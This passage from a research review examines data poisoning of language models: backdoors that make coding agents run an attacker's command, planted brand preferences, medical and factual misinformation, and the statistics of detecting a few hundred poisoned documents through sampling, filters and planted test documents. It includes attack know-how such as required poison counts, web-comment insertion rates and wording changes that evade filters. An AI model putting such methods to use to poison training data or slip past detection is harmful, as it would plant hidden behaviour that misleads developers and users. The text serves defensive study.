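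The comparison with the 2025 experiments also depends on how the poison is measured. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents had about 200 tokens each, or about 500,000 in total, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 longer documents that made every model write gibberish. Measured in gradient steps, the difference is larger. Spread over the model's roughly 122,000 batches, the 2,500 documents would give almost ten times as many poisoned steps as 250 documents could. By any of these measures, the agent had at least as much exposure to poison as the models that wrote gibberish, but its backdoor almost never worked.

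The most likely reason is that running a particular command in response to an unrelated request is harder to learn than producing gibberish. Post-training may also have erased part of what the model had learned. The experiment can't show which mattered more, because the pretrained model couldn't yet act as an agent, so a test before post-training would have missed most of what it had learned.

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs that covered all three model sizes and both triggers. The attack success rate after post-training was 0.0% in every run, even with 32 attempts. These are the only direct tests of the 2025 figure of 250 on a dangerous backdoor. However, the 250 short documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the poisoned text in the gibberish experiments. Nobody has tested whether 250 longer documents would work better.

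For these additional runs, the team trained each model on about the amount of text appropriate for its size (15, 40 or 100 billion tokens). This allows one comparison in which the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while model and corpus grow together, as in the main experiment of 2025. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the rate of success in at least one of 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. If poisoning depends on the number of documents, these rates should be similar. If it depends on their share of the corpus, the smallest model should have the highest rate, because its text had the largest share of poison. The results fit neither pattern, but they are too noisy to count against either, since there was only one run per model and identical runs differed considerably elsewhere in the study.

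### Brand preferences and fine-tuning

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how web comments reach training data, but they also trained models to test the effects of such comments. Their poison consisted of short texts, without a trigger, that favoured one company over a competitor. They used three pairs of companies, including Boeing and Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens.

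To test a model, the team gave it pairs of answers that were identical except that the two company names were swapped, and checked which answer the model assigned the higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference. The clean pretrained models scored between 52% and 55%. With 0.1% poison, models of every size scored between 71% and 74%.

The team then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, and most of the preference disappeared, especially in the larger models. At 65 million parameters, the poison had raised the score by 18.6 percentage points, of which 7.4 remained after fine-tuning. At 709 million, 0.9 of 20.7 points remained, and at 1.3 billion, 2.6 of 19.0. When the team wrote the poison in a more natural style, without marking it as a question and answer, none of the increase remained in the two largest models.

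Lowering the poison rate reduced the effect that remained after fine-tuning by less than one would expect. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.001% poison left an effect of 2.3 points, almost the same as 0.1% did. These effects were measured on 20 test items for each pair of companies, so ranking them would be unwise.

Graf and colleagues fixed the poison rate, so the larger models also got more poison, but their results still allow a rough comparison by amount. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on 260,000 to 280,000 poisoned tokens, although the larger model's corpus was 11 times the size. Before fine-tuning, their scores had risen by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the rises were 18.6 and 17.6 points. This suggests that the amount of poison can matter more than its share of the corpus, even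 for a preference that has no rare trigger. Other pairs fit this pattern less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens raised the 150-million-parameter model's score by 16 points, while 520,000 raised the largest model's by 11.

We also can't infer from a shift of 19 points how many users would get biased advice, because a model can assign one answer a higher probability than another and write neither.

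### Why the two studies disagree about scale

Larger models were more dangerous after post-training in Hu and colleagues' study but less affected in Graf and colleagues' study. The amount of poison can't explain this difference, because Hu and colleagues' models all trained on the same amount at the 0.1% rate, while Graf and colleagues' largest model trained on 20 times as much as their smallest and still retained less of its effect.

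A better explanation is that later training mainly removes behaviour that conflicts with its examples. Training adjusts a model where its predictions differ from the examples. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, and a backdoored model already handles them well, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor. The backdoor can still fade slowly as other adjustments disturb it, as Souly and colleagues saw when they continued training on clean text. A brand preference lacks this protection because it affects answers to ordinary questions, and chat fine-tuning changes how a model answers those. If larger models learn the new way of answering more thoroughly, they would also lose more of the preference.

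The terminal agents also differ in that their backdoor depends on skills learned in post-training. A larger model becomes better at writing commands, including the attacker's. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are also better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Neither team tested these explanations, and they could all be true.

Zhang and colleagues' results from 2024 partly fit this account. Safety training overwrote their backdoor for harmful requests even though it had a trigger, presumably because the safety examples paired the same kind of request with a refusal. But the product preferences they planted survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably remove such preferences from larger models, and the recipe and amount of poison probably matter.

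Extrapolating from either study to current commercial models is risky. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great at that scale, because the attack's success was still rising at 4 billion parameters. Their training didn't include the later pretraining stage on selected data that Olmo 3 and many other models go through, and they don't know how that stage would affect the poison. Their backdoor also reproduces one fixed command. We don't yet know whether poison could make a coding agent add subtle flaws suited to each program it works on, which would be considerably harder to notice.

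### Medical misinformation

Poisoning can also teach a model false facts, another harm that needs no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of the Pile, a public training dataset, with false medical articles written by a language model. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and began by replacing 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of these fields. The resulting models made more harmful statements about the targeted topics and about other medical subjects.

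The team then lowered the amount of poison. In the result that most reports quote, it replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot instead reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same poisoning rate. The increase is the better measure of the poison's effect because clean models also make medical mistakes.

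The team trained its models on altered copies of the Pile. NYU Langone, where members of the team work, overstates this when it describes them as injecting misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. For LLaMA 2, the team only estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles.

That estimate assumes the share of poison has to stay at 0.001%. If the number of articles matters instead, 2,000 might be enough. But false medical claims, unlike rare triggers, are contradicted by accurate text in the corpus. The Pile contains more than 14 million mentions of the 60 topics, and a larger corpus would probably contain more accurate text about each. The number of articles needed could therefore grow with the corpus, perhaps more slowly than the estimate assumes. Alber and colleagues' experiment doesn't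 show which of these possibilities is right.

TechSpot reports that neither careful prompting nor further training on instructions corrected the misinformation, and that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Standard tests can miss even a bias that has no trigger if they don't cover the subject it affects.

Alber and colleagues had more success checking a model's answers. They compared its medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as those between drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines this rate with the share of warnings that were correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one in five warnings was false. The method can be used without identifying the poisoned documents, but only in fields that have such a database.

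### Correcting a falsehood after training

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight existing models, with up to 48 billion parameters, on text that included false statements about capital cities. With 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons.

Training on clean text that didn't mention the affected countries failed to remove the falsehoods. In one set of runs on Qwen models, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. We would expect this if training removes only what it contradicts. The false statements may also have been more durable than poison scattered through pretraining because they came late in training and in large numbers.

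Training on the true statements did restore the direct answers. Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the models could use the restored facts. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a country's capital, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick one of eight cities. In the runs where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but only 10.8% of the picks were right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Clean models that had gone through the same correction reached 88.4%. Poisoned models reached 82.7% after correction when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. The 10.8% figure comes from three runs on one model.

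Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, and 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. They continued training a Qwen3.5 model with 100 short passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens, and prompted it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Fifteen of the 36 answers stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

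Only seven of the 15 answers gave the false figure of 183 arrests. The other eight gave 133, 18 or 13, so someone searching the answers for 183 would have missed more than half of them.

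## The arithmetic of finding a few hundred documents among billions

A developer can prevent a backdoor by finding enough of the poisoned documents that too few remain to implant it. The detection burden is how much the developer has to read, and how accurately they have to identify poisoned documents, to get the remaining number that low.

This section uses the example of a corpus of one billion documents, of which 250, or one in four million, are poisoned. The aim is to leave at most 100 poisoned documents, because the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested failed with 100 and worked with 250. The same formulas apply to backdoors with other thresholds.

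### Reading a random sample

Suppose that auditors read randomly chosen documents and recognise poison whenever they see it. If they read a fraction f of the corpus, each poisoned document has a probability of 1 − f of staying outside the sample. Their chance of meeting at least one of the 250 is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^250

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, a reviewer would have to read a random sample of about 1.2% of the documents, or 12 million. At a minute each, that would take one person about a century of full-time work. If 0.1% of the documents were poisoned, the reviewer would need to read only about 3,000, which would take little more than a week.

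The fraction of the corpus that auditors would have to read depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. With 250 poisoned documents it is 1.2%, which is about 350 million of the 29 billion documents in HPLT 3.0. So if the number of poisoned documents stays constant while corpora grow, random sampling becomes harder in proportion to corpus size. It would also become harder if a few long pages could poison a model as effectively as many short documents, which nobody has tested. With 25 poisoned pages instead of 250, auditors would have to read 11% of the corpus.

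Sampling works much better for common content. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, estimated how much pornography, gambling and other spam 11 open Chinese corpora contain. They trained a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, on a small sample of each corpus. A tokenizer gives frequent strings their own tokens, so common spam phrases appeared in its vocabulary, and a language model then sorted them into categories. In a test with 0.25% of a corpus, the estimated category shares had a relative error of 4.25%, and the audit ran 148 times faster than on the full text.

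Spam in these corpora made up between 0.5% and 83% of the text the team counted. A 0.25% sample of the example corpus would have only a 47% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned documents, and a single poisoned document would not make its trigger frequent enough to get its own token. Even in the Chinese test, the sample missed 23% of the tokens the full corpus produced, presumably the rarer ones.

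Choosing the documents more cleverly doesn't help much unless the auditor knows something about where the poison is or what it looks like. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved this for any search in which a reader has to judge each item. An auditor might read T documents from a clean corpus of N and correctly declare it clean. If an attacker had hidden m poisoned documents at random places in that corpus, the chance that any of them was among the T would be at most m × T / N. If none was, the auditor would see the same texts and wrongly declare the corpus clean. To keep this error rare, T has to be of the order of N / m, even if the auditor uses what they have already read to choose each new document.

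In the example, to show with 95% confidence that at most 100 poisoned documents remain, an auditor who samples at random has to read about 29 million documents and find no poisoned ones. By the theorem, any method with the same error rate that also passes a clean corpus 95% of the time has to read at least 9 million on average. Random sampling therefore requires at most about three times as much reading as the best possible method.

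Reading those 29 million documents would only establish that the corpus is safe. If it isn't, auditors still have to remove the poison. To expect to find 150 of the 250 poisoned documents by reading alone, they would have to read about 600 million documents, or 60% of the corpus.

### What a clean sample is worth

Finding nothing is still evidence, though often weak evidence. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that somebody has planted 250 documents and a 90% chance that nobody has planted any. (The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how common such attacks are.) If q = (1 − f)^250 is the chance that a sample would miss all 250, Bayes' rule gives the probability of poison after a perfectly read sample with no finds:

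0.1 × q / (0.1 × q + 0.9)

| Documents read | Chance of meeting at least one of the 250 | Probability of poison after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 9.98% |
| 1 million | 22% | 8.0% |
| 3 million | 53% | 5.0% |
| 12 million | 95% | 0.5% |

Reading a million documents therefore lowers the probability only from 10% to about 8%. For an attack that poisons 0.1% of all documents, reading 3,000 would lower it to about 0.5%. Reading 10,000 documents and finding nothing is good evidence against the attacks researchers worried about before 2025, but almost no evidence against the newer kind.

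These figures also depend on readers recognising every poisoned document they read. If they overlook half, reading a million documents lowers the probability only to 8.9%. If the poison looks like ordinary text to them, the probability stays at 10% however much they read.

### China's sampling rule

China's national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), specifies sample sizes and pass rates for checks of this kind. It took effect on 1 November 2025. According to its appendix of reference methods, assessors check by hand at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. They also use software, such as keyword searches and classifiers, to check at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that must pass.

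These checks look for illegal and "unhealthy" content, including incitement, pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Poisoning is not on the list, but the numbers illustrate what an official sample can detect. A random sample of 4,000 from the billion documents would have a 0.1% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned ones. If it did contain one, the corpus would still pass, because the rule allows 160 bad items in 4,000. Even if all 4,000 were fine, the assessors could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 750,000 documents in the corpus were bad.

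The software check covers far more text, a tenth of the corpus, which would contain about 25 of the poisoned documents. The chance of it containing none is negligible. But the check allows up to 2% of documents to fail, which is 2 million out of 100 million, so 25 more failures would make no difference to the result. A pass rate makes sense for content that does harm roughly in proportion to its share of the data, but a backdoor needs a fixed number of documents, so the check would have to limit the number instead.

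The standard separately requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors. It does not specify a method, and assessors only check that the provider has a technical procedure and records of using it.

### How much recall a filter needs

A filter can process the whole corpus, so the limit is its recall, the share of poisoned documents it detects. A filter with recall r leaves K × (1 − r) of K poisoned documents in the corpus. To leave at most 100, it needs a recall of at least 1 − 100/K.

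The recall a filter needs depends on how far the attacker has exceeded the threshold, and an attacker who plants 250 documents has not exceeded it by much. The formula therefore doesn't quite support Hu and colleagues' statement that filters need near-perfect recall.

| Poisoned documents in the corpus | Recall needed to leave 100 | Web pages the attacker has to try | Random documents to read for a 95% chance of meeting one |
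|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | about 190,000 | 12 million |
| 2,500 | 96% | about 1.9 million | 1.2 million |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | about 19 million | 120,000 |

The recall figures are averages. A filter that has a 60% chance of finding each of 250 poisoned documents would miss more than 100 of them nearly half the time. For a 95% chance of missing at most 100, it needs a recall of about 65%.

The third column uses an inclusion probability of 0.13%, which Graf and colleagues estimated for comments posted on web pages. An attacker who wants n documents in the corpus has to try commenting on about n / 0.0013 pages. Graf and colleagues think that automated commenting could reach between 100,000 and a million pages, which is enough for 250 documents but not for 2,500 at this inclusion probability. An attacker who controlled a widely used source, for example, would not face this limit.

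An attacker therefore has to plant more documents as the filter's recall rises. The same effect takes ten times as many documents against a filter with 90% recall as against no filter, and a hundred times as many against one with 99% recall. Attackers also have to plant the documents before they know which filter the developer will use, as Souly and colleagues point out, so a cautious attacker would plant more than necessary. But the extra documents make the poison easier to find by sampling. If there were 25,000 poisoned documents, one person could read enough in a year to have a 95% chance of finding one.

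Hu and colleagues' own results also test their statement. With the rare trigger, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell from 20.0% with about 500,000 poisoned documents to 0.8% with 50,000, the number that a filter with 90% recall would leave. A filter with 99.5% recall would have left 2,500 documents, and the rate with that many was 1.4%, so the higher recall would have brought no measurable benefit.

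Whether the remaining successes matter depends on who uses the agent. A success rate of about 1% in 32 attempts might be tolerable in a research tool but not in a product with millions of users. The tests with 50,000 and 2,500 documents were each run only once, with the weaker of the two triggers, so the recall needed against the stronger trigger could be quite different. Near-perfect recall is necessary if the attacker can plant far more documents than the threshold, or if the developer can't accept even rare successes. A mediocre filter may be enough against an attacker who can only just reach the threshold.

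### False alarms

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter flags about a million of the billion clean documents. Even with perfect recall, only about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. With 60% recall, it would be about one in 6,700.

Reading a million documents at a minute each takes about eight years of full-time work. A large company could pay for that, but its reviewers would read thousands of harmless documents for every poisoned one, which they would still have to recognise. A filter that catches every poisoned document would need a false positive rate of one in four million for half the documents it flags to be poisoned. Human review of everything a filter flags is therefore unrealistic unless the filter is extremely precise.

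Deleting the flagged documents without reading them takes much less work, and the developer loses only 0.1% of the data. The rules that cleaned the Olmo 3 web pages removed about 85% of them for reasons unrelated to poison. A developer could set a poison filter to delete 1% or even 5% of the corpus if this raised its recall enough. But the clean documents that a filter deletes are those that most resemble poison, so an aggressive filter might remove, for instance, a large part of the text about computer security.

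Deleting more data also raises recall, even if the documents are chosen at random. If a developer deletes a random 60% of the corpus, about 60% of the poisoned documents go with it, leaving about 100 of 250. The poisoned share of the data stays the same, but the number of poisoned documents falls, and these backdoors seem to depend on the number. A useful filter has to beat random deletion, so recall is informative only alongside the false positive rate.

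*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared how often published sets of poisoned text and their clean counterparts survive the filters that developers use to prepare training data. The survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived more often. Such filters therefore reduce the number of poisoned documents mainly by shrinking the whole dataset.

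A second, more careful check of the flagged documents can restore clean text that was flagged by mistake, but it can't recover poison that the first filter missed, and it usually clears some poison by mistake. If both stages have 90% recall, together they catch 81% of the poison. With 250 poisoned documents, about 48 remain, which is below the target. With 2,500, 475 remain, which is above it.

### Why average recall misleads

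The poisoned documents in an attack have features in common because they come from the same people and serve the same purpose. All the documents for the gibberish backdoor contained the same trigger. In Hu and colleagues' study, the topics and styles varied, but every document linked the trigger to a command with the same web address. The calculations so far have left out these shared features by treating each document as a separate chance of detection.

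This can make the defender's task far easier. Once somebody has recognised one poisoned document, a computer can search the whole corpus for the phrase or address and find the others in one pass. The first filter therefore needs to find only one document. With a recall of just 1.2%, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of the 250, the same chance that auditors get by reading 1.2% of the corpus. Somebody still has to notice that document among the false alarms. With that recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would flag about three poisoned documents and a million clean ones.

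The shared features can also work against the defender, because a filter that misses one document may miss all of them. For example, two filters could both have an average recall of 60% over many attacks of 250 documents each. One finds 60% of the documents in every attack and leaves about 100 each time. The other finds every document in six attacks out of ten and none in the remaining four. In those four attacks, the second filter would miss every document no matter how many the attacker planted.

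Detection results often look more like the second filter. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. The test compared ten combinations of a detection method and the part of the example it examined. Five of the ten found none of the poisoned examples, and the best found 40%. The average recall was about 10%, but few of the combinations scored close to that.

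Filters can also do well on one attack and badly on another. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters on 19 poisoned collections of images and text, each made with a different attack or training setup. Three existing filters had average recalls of 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%, and their relative performance varied substantially between attacks. The paper's new filter averaged 98.4%, and its recall never fell below 90%, which is the more useful figure. At 90% recall, it would miss 25 of the 250 documents in the example. Its average false positive rate was 5.4%, which would mean wrongly flagging 54 million documents out of a billion. A developer could delete that many documents but could not have people review them. The filter works on images with text, so the result may not carry over to web pages.

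Using several filters together helps only if they miss different things. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari express this as a product. If γ₁ is the share of the poison that the first filter finds, γ₂ the share of the remainder that the second finds, and so on, the share that all J filters miss is

(1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × … × (1 − γ_J)

Two filters with 60% recall would together find 84% of the 250 documents if their misses were independent, leaving 40. If the second finds only what the first has already found, γ₂ is zero and the combined recall stays at 60%. The second filter's own recall is 60% in both cases, so a developer has to test it on documents the first one missed. A better first filter leaves fewer of these to test with.

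Different cleaning methods seem to miss some of the same spam. MAPCC and SkyPile are two carefully cleaned Chinese corpora, and each contains more than half of the spam tokens that remain in the other. Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that existing filters have a common limitation. The overlap could also arise because many Chinese corpora draw on the same Common Crawl pages. Across all 11 corpora in their study, 96% of the spam tokens appeared in only one corpus, but several of those corpora had gone through much less cleaning.

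A clearer example is one of the poisoned collections in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, which consists of reviews with a rare word as the trigger. A filter for improbable text removed a slightly larger share of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones. The three complete text pipelines in the test don't include such a filter, and none of them removed a larger share of the poisoned reviews. Running all three in a row would therefore probably not have helped.

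### Planting test documents to measure recall

A developer needs to know the filter's recall to use any of these formulas, but can't calculate it from the filter's output alone. If reviewers confirm that 150 flagged documents are poisoned, the corpus could contain 250 poisoned documents or 25,000. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that, without assumptions about the poison, reading flagged documents puts no useful limit on how many poisoned documents the filter missed. The flagged documents would look the same even if every unflagged document were poisoned.

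Reading a sample of the unflagged documents puts an upper limit on how many targets the filter missed, but the usefulness of that limit depends on how common the target is. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences as relevant to some topic. Auditors read 300 unflagged sentences and find nothing relevant, then read 500 flagged ones and find 100 relevant. These results show with 95% confidence that the filter's recall is at least 85%. If auditors read 300 unflagged documents in the billion-document corpus and found nothing, up to about 12 million poisoned ones could remain. Lowering that limit to 100 would take the 29 million readings calculated earlier.

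A developer can avoid this problem by planting test documents. The developer writes harmless imitations of a known kind of poison, mixes them into the corpus and records where each one is, so nobody has to search for them. After running the filter, the developer counts how many of them it flagged, then removes all the planted documents before training.

A small number of test documents is enough to set a lower bound on a filter's recall. If the filter finds all n test documents, its recall on documents of that kind is at least 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. Six documents are enough to show a recall of at least 60%, 74 to show at least 96%, and 748 to show at least 99.6%.

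These numbers hold only if the test documents are independent of each other, which is hard to achieve. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of poisoned memory in AI agents, used 36 test scenarios that contained only six different texts. Counting every trial separately gave one measured rate an uncertainty range of 94% to 97%, while counting only the different texts widened the range to 55% to 100%. Similarly, 748 planted documents written from six templates may give a developer no more information than six documents would. Finding them all would then show a recall of at least about 61%, not 99.6%.

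Varying the wording of the planted documents solves only part of the problem, because they are still of a kind the developer thought of. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari analyse tests in which a fixed procedure generates variants of known items, and stress that the resulting guarantee covers only variants from that procedure. A filter that finds every planted page of gibberish may miss a poisoned document that reads like ordinary technical advice.

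Testing on many kinds of poison is better, but those kinds may still not represent future attacks. The *TraceGuard* filter achieved at least 90% recall on all 19 of its test collections. If future attacks were drawn at random from the same pool as these 19, we could be 95% confident that the filter would reach that recall on at least 85% of them. But attackers don't choose at random. They can read about the same filters and tests, and they have good reason to try something that isn't among the 19.

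Developers also can't reuse the same test documents after adjusting the filter. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require that the filter be final before anyone looks at the test results. If a developer sees which planted documents the filter missed and adjusts it to find them, a second run with the same documents measures only how well the adjustment worked. A fair test then needs new documents, preferably written by people who don't know how the filter works.

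A filter that finds only 30% of the planted documents is clearly inadequate against a kind of poison that is already public. If a filter finds all of them, the developer still doesn't know its recall on poison that nobody has described yet.

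## What review of the text can catch

Content review ranges from fixed rules that need almost no computation per page to language models that read every document. Every method depends on a visible difference between poisoned and clean text, such as odd formatting, improbable words, a repeated phrase or a suspicious instruction. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used have several of these signs, but other published examples of poisoned text have almost none.

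No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply any of these methods to a pretraining corpus of realistic size with a few hundred poisoned documents. Most tests use fine-tuning sets with thousands of examples, of which between 1% and 100% are poisoned. This difference matters a great deal for methods that compare documents with one another, but little for a filter that judges each document separately, because such a filter's recall doesn't depend on how many other documents there are.

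### Rules and quality filters

The filters that need the least compute check surface features, such as a page's length or the share of its words that contain a letter. Quality classifiers need slightly more compute and score how closely a page resembles examples of good text.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* comes closest to testing these filters under real conditions. It reproduced three published pipelines for text (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM) and one for code (StarCoder2), and ran up to 2,000 documents of each kind through them. Some came from Poison Fountain, a public service that feeds faulty text and code to web crawlers. Three annotators checked 322 of these documents and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 68% of them.

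The code pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the code documents that the annotators checked, 66.5% were faulty before filtering, and 65.2% of those that remained afterwards were faulty, so the pipeline barely separated working code from broken code.

Far less of the Poison Fountain text survived: 50.8% under C4, 13.0% under FineWeb and 0.1% under DCLM. But most of the removals came from a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter. Poison Fountain text is mostly written as technical documentation, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often, with only 0.3% of it surviving FineWeb. The rule removed text because of its format, so the same mistakes in a different format could easily have passed.

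Quality classifiers can pass poison more often than ordinary web pages. DCLM's classifier rated 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text as good enough to keep, but only 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. If 250 poisoned documents passed at the rate of ordinary pages, about 28 would remain, well below the 100 that failed to implant the gibberish backdoor. At Poison Fountain's rate, about 107 would remain. A strict quality filter therefore offers some protection because it discards so much text, but it offers much less against poison that reads like a helpful explanation.

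A classifier from Nvidia rated all of the pretraining poison in *Winter Soldier* (2025) as low quality. But the researchers had not tried to disguise it, and a classifier that rejects nearly nine in ten ordinary pages would reject most poison anyway. The 0.13% inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments also already accounts for losses to filters, so deducting those losses again would count the same protection twice.

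### Improbable text and rare strings

A perplexity filter scores each document with a language model and removes the least predictable ones. It should easily catch the gibberish documents. Each one starts with ordinary text, but after the trigger it consists of hundreds of tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000.

Random tokens have no pattern for a model to learn. If they come evenly from a vocabulary of V tokens, no model that uses this vocabulary can expect an average perplexity below V. A document's perplexity is the geometric mean of the perplexities of its parts, weighted by length. If half of a document had a perplexity of 30 and the other half were random, the whole would have a perplexity of about

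√(30 × 200,000) ≈ 2,400

The median perplexity for web text in *Anti-AI in the Wild* was 42. In the actual poisoned documents, the random part is usually much longer than the ordinary part, which would raise the perplexity further.

Souly and colleagues did not test a filter, so this is an inference from how they built the documents. A filter would also delete some clean pages, because tables, encoded data and text in rare languages can be just as unpredictable. Developers would have to add the filter, since none of the three text pipelines includes one.

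Those pipelines do remove a lot of nonsense without it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested pages of automatically generated text that sounds plausible for a few words at a time but makes no sense overall. Between 5.6% and 6.7% of these pages survived FineWeb. The survival rate for the raw crawl was 8.7%, but only 28.1% of the crawl was in English, so up to 31% of its English pages may have survived. The nonsense therefore probably survived much less often than ordinary English pages.

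Reviewers can also look for the trigger itself. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) compared how often each word appeared in a suspect fine-tuning set and in a trusted one. On a published set of poisoned examples with an invented word as the trigger, this check found all of the poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones. It would be less conclusive on a web corpus, where many harmless strings, such as surnames, product codes and misspellings, also appear a few hundred times.

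Perplexity doesn't help detect poison written in fluent language, which is often more predictable than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) measured this for poisoned versions of three datasets, and *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) did so for answers with a planted bias. The table gives medians for the datasets and averages for the biased answers. The studies scored text with different models, so perplexities are comparable only within a row.

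| Text | Reported by | Clean perplexity | Poisoned perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 24.7 | 20.7 |
| Tweets | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 233.1 | 59.0 |
| Requests that test for needless refusals | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 92.4 | 34.8 |
| Biased answers | *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* | 14.1 | 7.8 |
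| Poison Fountain text, compared with web text | *Anti-AI in the Wild* | 42 | 31 |

A filter for improbable text, set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, caught 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions and none of the poison in the study's other two datasets. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning and found that a cut-off strict enough to remove 15% of the poison also removed 18% of the clean examples, which is slightly worse than deleting examples at random.

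A developer could instead remove the most predictable text. This would have worked quite well on the tweets and the refusal tests, where a randomly chosen poisoned example was more predictable than a randomly chosen clean one more than 90% of the time. But it would have missed the gibberish, and it would probably delete a lot of harmless text, since the web is full of fluent, formulaic writing. Whether to remove the most or the least predictable text depends on the kind of poison, which the developer doesn't know.

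### Phrases that recur across documents

Poisoned documents have to teach a model the same behaviour, so they often have something in common even when each looks harmless. Most pipelines already include deduplication, which catches the crudest cases. *Anti-AI in the Wild* followed pages from three sites that serve generated text to crawlers. One site reused the same pages under many addresses, and removing duplicates reduced its 179 archived pages to 55. The other two sites generated new text for each address, and only 16 of their 525 archived pages were duplicates.

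*TraceGuard* looks for subtler similarities in collections of images with text. It represents each image and each text by an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar items. For each example, it checks whether the examples with the most similar images also have the most similar texts. It also counts how often the example's phrases occur elsewhere and tests whether removing one would make the text fit similar images better. It flags examples that look unusual on several of these measures. If the flagged examples share a phrase that is uncommon in the rest of the collection, the filter can expand or narrow the flagged set to the examples that contain that phrase.

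The method found an average of 98.4% of the poison, which was usually enough to stop an attack. Against models trained on the filtered data, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. In one of the others, the filter found 91% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% without filtering. In a separate run, removing all the poison reduced its success rate to 1.6%.

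The paper also reports several limits that matter for a large text corpus:

- In one attack, the filter missed the poison at all four of the tested poison rates below 5% of examples.
- It removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean collections with a single source, and 20% from a clean collection with mixed sources.
- When an attacker who knew how the filter worked varied the wording in another attack, recall fell to 12.7%, and the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering.

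Changes that evade the filter can also weaken the attack. In one test, changing both images and wording reduced the filter's recall to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any filter fell from 87.4% to 8.1%.

The filter would have less information to use on web text without images, because only its phrase measurements carry over directly to plain text. On five attacks, the full method kept the attack success rate at or below 3.2%. The rate was between 50% and 100% without the phrase measurements, and about as high when the filter kept them but lacked two of the comparisons between images and text.

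The small number of poisoned documents is an even bigger obstacle. If the initial suspects made up 1% of a billion documents, the 250 poisoned documents would be at most 0.0025% of those ten million suspects. A phrase shared by the poisoned documents would hardly stand out. Phrase search is therefore most useful after somebody has found a first poisoned document.

### Outliers among embeddings

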